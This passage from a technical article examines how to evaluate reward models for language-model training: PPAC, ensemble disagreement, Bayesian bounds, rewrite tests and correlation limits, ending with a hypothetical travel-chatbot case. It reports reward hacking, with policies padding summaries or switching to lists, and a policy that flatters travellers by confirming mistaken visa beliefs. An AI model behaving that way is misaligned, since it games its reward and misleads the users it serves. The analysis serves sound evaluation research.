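where $V^E(s')$ is the value of the next state when the expert continues from there. There would then be no need for PPAC. Demonstrations can't contain that much information. A driver who always stops at red lights doesn't reveal whether running one would cost a fine or a life. The estimated values must therefore depend partly on choices built into the algorithm.

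An exact step in the chain can make the policy worse, although Wang, Ou and colleagues also state that every such step improves it. Suppose an agent can turn right for a reward of 1, or turn left into a room where one lever gives a reward of 2 and the others give nothing. The expert turns left and pulls the rewarded lever. The first policy turns left half the time but, once in the room, pulls that lever only 1% of the time, so its average reward is 0.51. After one step with $\alpha = 1$, it turns left 73% of the time but still pulls the rewarded lever on only 7% of its visits to the room, and its average falls to 0.37. The next two steps raise the average to 0.75 and then 1.58. The average drops at first because $Q^E$ scores a left turn as if the expert would take over in the room. In this chain of four policies, the golden reward function itself would get a PPAC of only 0.8.

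The researchers describe PPAC as more a necessary sign of quality than a sufficient one, because a high score applies only to the kinds of behaviour in the data. A low score is evidence against a reward model if the chain is in the right order.

### Disagreement between reward models

If two reward models rank a pair of responses in opposite orders, at least one of them is wrong, whichever response is truly better. Two reward models that disagree on a share $d$ of pairs therefore have an average error rate of at least $d/2$, and calculating this bound requires no labels. Agreement doesn't show that the models are right, since both may make the same error.

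*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) shows that reward models with nearly the same test accuracy can often disagree about which response is best. The team pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times per task. Among the 25 reward models for a given task and size, test accuracy had a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points. Yet on summaries and on answers from an assistant, two reward models from different pretraining runs picked a different best response out of 16 more than half the time. If each prompt has one truly best response, the average reward model therefore missed it on more than a quarter of the prompts. Training a policy on one of the summary reward models increased the disagreement. Reward models that shared a pretraining run agreed much more, and so overrated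 the same responses.

Developers can also use disagreement during training, by lowering the reward when several reward models give different scores. With $k$ reward models $r_1, \ldots, r_k$ and their average $\bar{r}$, Coste and colleagues used

$$\bar{r}(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(r_i(x,y)-\bar{r}(x,y)\big)^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the deduction. They also tried taking the lowest of the five scores. Under best-of-n, both methods prevented overoptimization even with 25% of the labels flipped. Under PPO they needed help from a KL penalty of 0.01, whereas a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance. A synthetic golden model judged all of this.

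Eisenstein and colleagues got less encouraging results with human preference data. For their largest reward models, best-of-n summaries beat the initial policy's 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five from one pretraining run and 90% with five from different runs. A larger reward model judged the comparisons. But the policies still learned tricks that all five reward models scored highly. The share of assistant answers written as lists rose from roughly 8% in the preference data to about 50%. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original text. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong.

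Disagreement cannot reveal such tricks. Write each reward model's score as

$$r_i = r^* + b + e_i$$

where $b$ is an error that all the reward models share and $e_i$ is one model's own error. The difference between two scores is $e_i - e_j$, so $b$ drops out, although it shifts the average in full. If $b$ and each $e_i$ are independent with variance 1, averaging five reward models reduces the variance of the error from 2 to 1.2, and no number of additional models brings it below 1. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimization moves the policy to unfamiliar kinds of text, where all the reward models extend the same pattern in the same wrong direction.

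*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same point about panels of AI judges and cites Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025), who found correlated errors across more than 350 language models. According to *Judging the Judges* (2026), discarding the responses on which judges disagree may remove cases in which one judge correctly flags a safety problem that the others missed.

How informative agreement is depends on how the reward models differ. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models that share one Gemma-2B language model and have only 2,048 trainable parameters each. Any blind spot in the shared model will affect all ten. Reward models built on language models pretrained on different data would provide a better test, but few developers can afford to pretrain several language models for this purpose.

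### Lower bounds and doctored inputs

In 2019 Brown and Niekum tried to compute a lower bound on how well a policy performs under the unknown reward function. They drew many reward functions from a posterior distribution rather than fitting a single one to the preferences. In this distribution, a reward function is more probable the better it explains the preferences. With 1,000 draws, one computes the policy's average reward under each and takes the 50th lowest as the bound. If the method's assumptions hold, the policy's true performance is at least that good with a probability of about 95%.

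The method assumes that the golden reward function belongs to the same family as the sampled reward functions, and that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. Brown and Niekum tested it on Atari games, where an agent that did nothing could look good by this measure. If the ranked demonstrations contain no such agent, the preferences provide little reason to score it low, and every plausible reward function may overrate it. The bound accounts for disagreement among the sampled reward functions, so, like an ensemble, it can miss an error they all share. A developer who anticipates this problem can add a comparison in which the idle agent loses.

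Changing the input and watching the score can also reveal faults. Michaud and colleagues found faults in their grid-game reward model this way, using hand-made scenes. They didn't have to train a policy, but they had to know the aim of the game to recognize that a high score for a scene without a goal block was a mistake.

*reWordBench*, by Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), applies a similar idea to language. It rewrites the inputs of a reward-model benchmark in ways that should preserve their meaning or the ranking of the responses. Leading reward models became much less accurate, and for some changes they did worse than guessing. Part of such a test needs no labels. If a rewrite leaves both responses as good as they were, a reward model that reverses their order must be wrong either before or after the change. This assumes that the rewrite makes no difference to people, which is safer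 to assume for an extra space than for a change of tone. Passing is weak evidence that a reward model is accurate, because one that always scores the longer response higher will rank responses consistently under any rewrite that preserves length.

### How researchers know that the checks work

A developer can run these checks without a golden reward function, but the researchers who devised them still needed some known standard to test whether they work.

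| Check | Assumption in place of the golden reward function | What a good result supports | Standard used to validate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAC | The person's ranking is right | Agreement on the ranked behaviour | Success in games and simulators |
| PPAC | The preferred trajectories come from an optimal policy | Agreement on behaviour like that in the data | Built-in rewards of two simulated tasks |
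| Disagreement | Reward models make different errors | Little, since it can only expose faults | Golden models and AI judges |
| Bayesian bound | The golden reward function is in the chosen family | A minimum level of performance | Atari scores |
| Rewriting | The rewrite doesn't affect quality | Little, since it can only expose faults | Benchmark labels |

Only the Bayesian bound is meant to certify a policy, and its certificate is only as reliable as its assumptions. A developer might read TAC and PPAC scores as certificates, but a high score is no evidence about behaviour outside the data. Mirage, the reward function that Gleave and colleagues designed to fool EPIC, could score well on either if none of the test trajectories reached the spot behind the wall.

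Suppose a developer trusts PPAC for a chatbot because it ranked five reward functions correctly in HalfCheetah. This is justified only if the chatbot preferences resemble the HalfCheetah data in the ways that matter, including that the preferred examples come from an optimal policy. To check directly whether PPAC works for chatbots, the developer would have to train chatbots on several reward models, grade them, and compare the grades with the reward models' PPAC scores. The grading would again require a substitute for the true reward, such as voters, judges or a golden model.

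Simulators are still useful for testing these checks, because if a check fails when the true reward is known, there is little reason to trust it when the true reward is inaccessible. The do-nothing agent and the shared bias toward lists are examples of such failures. A check's success in a simulator carries over less easily to chatbots, because simulated tasks tend to have short, explicit goals and use agents trained on the true reward as experts, while the people who label chatbot responses disagree and make mistakes.

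When two reward models contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong. This follows from logic, so confirming it takes no experiment and no substitute for the true reward that would itself need validating. But finding out whether reward models that disagree less also produce better policies requires trained policies and some way to grade them.

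## What a correlation with a substitute says about the true reward

A study that validates a predictor usually reports a correlation. The researchers use several reward models to produce policies, grade those policies with a substitute for the true reward, and find that the predictor and the grades correlate at, say, 0.64. A different set of reward models might have given a very different correlation, and statistical methods can estimate how different. The substitute's grades may also differ from those the true reward would give. Statistical methods can only set limits on the effect of that difference, and the limits depend on an unknown quantity.

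### Counting reward models

The sample size of such a study is the number of reward models, not the number of prompts. To find the margin of error for a correlation $r$, statisticians use Fisher's transformation,

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

With $n$ independent reward models, the Fisher transform $z$ of the correlation is roughly normal with a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n-3}$. Wen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 under PPO, which gives a $z$ of 0.758. With ten reward models, the 95% margin is $1.96/\sqrt{7} = 0.741$, so the 95% interval for $z$ runs from 0.017 to 1.499, which corresponds to correlations from 0.02 to 0.90.

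| Study | Reward models | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RewardBench 2*, best-of-16 | 113 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Frick and colleagues, human votes | 9 | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| Wen and colleagues, PPO | 10 | 0.64 | 0.02 to 0.90 |
| Shang and colleagues, RLOO | 13 | 0.40 | −0.19 to 0.78 |

The value for Shang and colleagues is an upper bound on their correlations. These are rank correlations, for which this interval is slightly too narrow.

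Treating Wen and colleagues' 90 pairs as independent would make the confidence interval too narrow, at 0.50 to 0.75. A correlation of 0.6 can be distinguished from zero with 11 reward models, but narrowing its confidence interval to about 0.1 on either side takes roughly 160 models.

The formula for the interval assumes independent cases, but reward models come in families that share a base model or training data, so 113 of them may carry less information than 113 unrelated models would. *RewardBench 2* mixes public reward models with ones that its researchers trained using different base models, data and settings. If the 113 carried only as much information as 30 unrelated models, the interval would run from 0.74 to 0.94.

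Medical researchers face the same problem in counting data points. Drug trials often measure a surrogate endpoint, such as the time until a tumour grows, because measuring survival takes years. To check the surrogate, researchers plot treatments' effects on it against their effects on survival. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* explains that each trial supplies one data point, however many patients it enrolled. According to *Surrogate threshold effect based on a meta-analysis for the predictive value*, the German institute IQWiG accepts a surrogate only if the correlation's lower confidence limit is above 0.85. The 0.87 in the table would narrowly fail, because its lower limit is 0.82. The cut-off is arbitrary, as *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* says of IQWiG's values, but it is still worth judging a predictor by its lower limit.

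### How the range of candidates changes the correlation

A correlation also depends on how much the reward models differ. At a correlation of 0.87, the predictor explains 76% of the variance in the grades and leaves 24% unexplained. If a developer's own candidates have only half the spread in benchmark scores, and the relation is linear with the same scatter around the line, the explained variance falls to a quarter of its former size and the correlation drops to 0.66. With a quarter of the spread, the correlation is 0.40. A developer can therefore find a much weaker correlation among its shortlisted models than the published one, even when both are correct.

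The reverse happened in *RewardBench 2*, where three deliberately damaged reward models widened the range and raised the correlations. Its PPO results didn't follow a straight line either, so this calculation would not work for them.

### From the substitute to the true reward

Even if X correlates positively with Y, and Y with Z, X can correlate negatively with Z, though people tend to assume otherwise. Good Morning America retells an example that Langford, Schwertman and Owens published in 2001. Among New York Yankees batters, those who hit more triples tended to have more base hits, and those with more base hits tended to hit more home runs, but those who hit more triples tended to hit fewer home runs.

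The same can happen with a predictor, a substitute and golden reward. For each reward model, let $P$ be the predictor's value, $S$ the substitute's grade for the policy and $G$ the grade that golden reward would give. Put all three on a scale with mean 0 and variance 1. Let $p$ be the correlation between $P$ and $S$, which the study reports, and $q$ the correlation between $S$ and $G$. Yasenov, in *Correlation is Not (Always) Transitive*, splits each outer variable into a part that the middle one explains and a remainder:

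$$P = pS + e, \qquad G = qS + f$$

The remainders $e$ and $f$ are uncorrelated with $S$ and have variances of $1-p^2$ and $1-q^2$. Multiplying the two equations and averaging gives

$$\mathrm{corr}(P,G) = pq + \mathrm{Cov}(e,f)$$

A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations in size (the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality), so the correlation with golden reward lies within

$$pq \pm \sqrt{(1-p^2)(1-q^2)}$$

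Take $p = 0.87$ and suppose that $q = 0.8$. The product is 0.696 and the square root is 0.296, so the predictor's correlation with golden reward is between 0.40 and 0.99. With $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.7$, the range is −0.15 to 0.99, so the predictor's correlation with golden reward could be slightly negative even though $p$ and $q$ are both fairly high.

Cook (2019), in *Nearly parallel is nearly transitive*, treats variables as directions and correlations as cosines of the angles between them, which makes the limits easier to remember. Correlations of 0.87 and 0.8 correspond to angles of 29.5 and 36.9 degrees. At worst the two angles add up to 66.4 degrees, which gives a correlation of 0.40. Once the sum passes 90 degrees, even the sign is uncertain. *When is correlation transitive* shows that if $p$ and $q$ are equal, both have to exceed about 0.71 to guarantee a positive correlation. Guaranteeing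 a correlation of at least 0.5 takes about 0.87 for both.

*When is correlation transitive* adds that correlation does carry over on average for "generic" variables. If $e$ and $f$ are unrelated, the resulting correlation is $pq$. But a predictor and a substitute are rarely generic, since both often derive from the judgments of similar people or models.

Suppose policies differ in real quality and answer length, which are uncorrelated. The substitute and two predictors all reward both, but in different proportions.

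| | Weight on quality | Weight on length | Correlation with substitute | Correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute | 0.80 | 0.60 | – | 0.80 |
| Predictor A | 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Predictor B | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.40 |

The two predictors would score equally in a study that used this substitute, however many reward models the study included. Yet predictor A measures almost nothing but quality, while predictor B mostly measures length. Because predictor B shares a bias with the substitute, its correlation with the true reward is at the low end of the range.

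Errors that the predictor doesn't share instead lower the reported correlation. If the substitute's errors are all unrelated noise, the true correlation is $p/q$. With $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.7$, it would be 0.86. With $p = 0.87$ and $q = 0.8$, the formula gives 1.09, which is impossible, so the predictor must share some of the substitute's errors. The same is true whenever $p$ is greater than $q$.

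### The number nobody knows

All of this depends on $q$, and calculating $q$ would require golden rewards for every policy. Most published figures that resemble $q$ measure agreement on single responses, such as how often an AI judge picks the same answer as a person, whereas $q$ concerns whole policies.

Medicine distinguishes these two levels. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for trial reports, calls for evidence that the surrogate is associated with the outcome in patients, and that treatments which move the surrogate move the outcome by a corresponding amount. Its example of weak support is a hormone whose level correlates with mortality in observational data. Its example of stronger support is blood pressure, for which a pooled analysis of randomized trials links changes in blood pressure to changes in mortality.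 The counterpart for a reward model would be evidence that policies which improve on the substitute also improve in real quality.

A correlation measured across whole models can also mislead if those models differ from one another more than the policies in the study do. In Frick and colleagues' data, one reward model's ranking of 20 language models had a correlation of 0.95 with the voters' ranking. Policies trained from a single starting model are much more alike. If they had a fifth of the spread and the errors stayed the same size, the correlation would fall to 0.52. *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies* (Safer and Watson, 2008) applies the correlation limits to combining results from different studies. Someone who takes $p$ from one study and $q$ from another has to assume that both would hold for the same set of policies.

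Comparing the judge with human voters doesn't remove the problem, because the voters are a substitute too. Suppose that a predictor has a correlation of 0.87 with an AI judge, the judge 0.9 with voters, and voters 0.9 with golden reward. The angles whose cosines are these correlations add up to 81 degrees, so the three high correlations guarantee a correlation of only 0.15 between the predictor and golden reward.

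Sampling error weakens the guarantee further. Replacing 0.87 with 0.82, the low end of the Fisher interval, while keeping $q$ at 0.8 lowers the guaranteed correlation from 0.40 to 0.31. In a study of ten reward models, the limits are so wide that they provide almost no information.

Medical researchers can eventually check how well a surrogate did by counting how many patients are alive after five years. Nobody will ever be able to measure golden reward directly, so any value for $q$ still depends on an argument about the substitute, supported by whatever checks the researchers can make.

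### Benchmarks tested by their own designers

The people who design a benchmark often also choose the tests meant to validate it. Because they know what the benchmark measures, they naturally pick tests of the same thing, which can make the result too favourable even if they are honest.

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, from September 2025, found that its own benchmark, CARB, predicted the quality of trained policies far better than M-RewardBench did. (The sentence reporting this result calls the benchmark CARE, which is otherwise the name of a separate preference dataset.) The two tests of the trained policies, BLEnD and OMGEval, are about cultural knowledge, while M-RewardBench is a translation of a general benchmark. CARB should therefore predict the results of these tests better, and the comparison is fair for a developer who cares about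 culture.

The size of the win is less certain. One of the 17 published rows has an M-RewardBench accuracy of 31%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. It also has the same name as another row, so a labelling or scoring mistake seems likely. Recalculating the share of variance explained without that row gives a different result.

| Test of the policies | CARB, 17 rows | M-RewardBench, 17 rows | CARB, 16 rows | M-RewardBench, 16 rows |
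|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEnD | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| OMGEval | 0.65 | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.23 |

CARB still does better, but the rival is no longer hopeless. One suspect row produced most of its failure.

The same paper's best-of-16 experiment, with 20 reward models, four policies and three tests, has a similar problem. Its appendix gives one table of policy rankings for each benchmark, and the rankings differ between tables even though the choice of benchmark has no effect on how well a policy does. With one policy on BLEnD, for example, the same reward model is seventh in CARB's table and last in M-RewardBench's. Averaged over the twelve combinations of policy and test, the published Spearman correlations are 0.66 for CARB and 0.27 for M-RewardBench. Using the rankings from CARB's table for both raises M-RewardBench's average to 0.49. Unless the tables come from separate runs, at least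 one of them is wrong.

GPT-4o also links CARB to its tests, because it wrote or translated many of CARB's prompts and graded the policies' open-ended answers. But the third test in the best-of-16 experiment scores final answers for accuracy, without GPT-4o as the judge, and CARB's correlations there were 0.61 to 0.77. Preferences shared by the benchmark and the judge therefore can't explain all of CARB's success. CARB is probably the better predictor for cultural tasks, but by a smaller margin than the published figures suggest.

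*Personalized RewardBench* (April 2026) calls its benchmark a faithful predictor of how a reward model will steer a policy, but its Spearman correlations are only 0.26 and 0.37. An appendix confirms that they come from six reward models, three from the Skywork family and three from InternLM2. With six models, a correlation must reach 0.886 to be significant at the 5% level. If there were no real relationship, correlations at least as far from zero as these would occur 66% and 50% of the time, respectively.

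The paper defends its rankings on the grounds that each reward model's accuracy was measured on about 1,000 comparisons per topic. This makes each accuracy more precise, but the correlations are still computed from only six reward models. They depend heavily on one of these, the smallest InternLM2 model. It had by far the lowest accuracy, 54% on average, but its policies came second under both methods. Without it, the correlations would be 0.70 and 0.90. With so few models, one unexpected result can determine whether a benchmark seems to predict performance well or not at all.

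Another of its measures, NDCG, is high but provides only weak evidence. NDCG gives most weight to the top of a ranking, and it is 0.92 for best-of-n and 0.93 for PPO. The benchmark put the best of the six reward models first, which a random ranking does one time in six, and any ranking that does so scores at least 0.90 on this version of NDCG.

The outcome measure also closely resembles the benchmark. The benchmark's preferred responses follow a user's personal criteria, and an AI judge grades the policies by the same criteria. The judge agreed with people on 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs, but each pair contrasts a response that follows the criteria with one written to ignore them. To compare the policies, the judge had to distinguish between best-of-16 averages that ranged only from 0.18 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1.

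### A worked case

A hypothetical example shows how a developer might do better. A company is building a chatbot for travellers and has twelve candidate reward models, two from each of six families. It can afford only one full-size training run. It can also train a small policy against each candidate, and it wants to know whether a cheap test could replace this step in future.

The company picks two substitutes with different weaknesses. The first is a policy's score on 1,000 questions with known answers about visa rules, opening hours and fares, which doesn't measure whether an answer is friendly or curt. The second is the policy's win rate against the initial policy on open requests. The company estimates this rate with an AI judge and corrects the estimate with 300 human votes per policy. Voters notice tone, but they may also reward flattery, which doesn't raise the score on the factual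 questions.

Before looking at any results, the company sets aside four reward models, I to L. They make up two whole families, because a close relative of a model it has already studied would not be a fresh test. It uses the other eight to choose among five predictors. Accuracy on the company's own comparisons does best. It correlates at 0.74 with correct answers and 0.75 with win rates.

These figures are too favorable because the company picked the winner after seeing the results. Gelman (2014), in *Correlation does not even imply correlation*, contrasts random pairs of variables that happen to be correlated with a pair that someone selected while looking for a pattern. With eight reward models, a useless predictor has a 2.5% chance of reaching a significant positive correlation with a given substitute. If the company tries five independent useless predictors, the chance that at least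 one reaches a significant positive correlation is 12%.

The company therefore writes down a prediction that the most accurate of the remaining four will be in the top two both by correct answers and by win rate. If accuracy were useless and the two substitutes were unrelated, this would still happen a quarter of the time, so success would be only mild support. Failure would be a clear warning. The company then trains and grades the last four policies.

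| Reward model | Accuracy | Correct answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 44% | 49% |
| B | 65% | 41% | 53% |
| C | 66% | 47% | 50% |
| D | 68% | 45% | 55% |
| E | 69% | 49% | 51% |
| F | 71% | 46% | 57% |
| G | 73% | 48% | 54% |
| H | 74% | 51% | 56% |
| I (set aside) | 67% | 45% | 52% |
| J (set aside) | 70% | 48% | 54% |
| K (set aside) | 76% | 42% | 61% |
| L (set aside) | 72% | 50% | 57% |

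Ranking the four reward models by accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by win rate, which would happen by chance once in 24 times. But K, the most accurate, ranks last by correct answers, so the claim fails on that measure.

Staff read a sample of K's answers and find that the policy tends to confirm whatever the traveller already believes, including that no visa is needed. The people who labelled the company's comparisons and the voters apparently both liked such answers, which is why K's accuracy and win rate are high. If votes had been the only substitute, the company would have found a correlation of 0.84 over the twelve models and chosen K.

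The correlation with correct answers is only 0.37. The two substitutes have almost no correlation with each other (−0.03), and this limits how good they can be. Golden reward can't point in nearly the same direction as two measures that are at right angles to each other. If the correlation between two substitutes is $c$, at least one of them has a correlation with golden reward of no more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}$$

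which here is 0.70. The formula doesn't reveal which substitute is the poorer one, and in a sample of twelve, $c$ itself is uncertain.

The company can also adapt the surrogate threshold effect, which *Surrogate threshold effect based on a meta-analysis for the predictive value* defines as the smallest effect on the surrogate that implies a real effect on the outcome. Here, the threshold is how much more accurate one reward model must be than another for the company to be 95% sure that its policy will win more votes. A straight-line fit to the twelve points puts this threshold at nearly 10 percentage points, and only six of the 66 possible pairs are that far apart. Even for predicting votes, where the correlation is high, accuracy can only separate very good candidates from very bad ones.

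That leaves the choice of a reward model. H and L are the only two that beat the average on both substitutes, and the differences between them are smaller than the margin of error, so the company takes H because it is cheaper to run. It could truthfully announce that accuracy "predicts human preference, with a correlation of 0.84". A more useful statement would be:

> We used twelve reward models from six families to train one small policy with PPO. Accuracy on our own comparisons correlated at 0.84 with win rates among voters (95% interval 0.52 to 0.95) and at 0.37 with correct answers (−0.26 to 0.78). The claim we fixed in advance failed on the four reward models we set aside, because training with the most accurate one made the policy agree with mistaken users. We chose a reward model that did well on both measures. We don't know how closely either measure follows what travellers really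 want, or whether the ranking will hold for the full-size policy.
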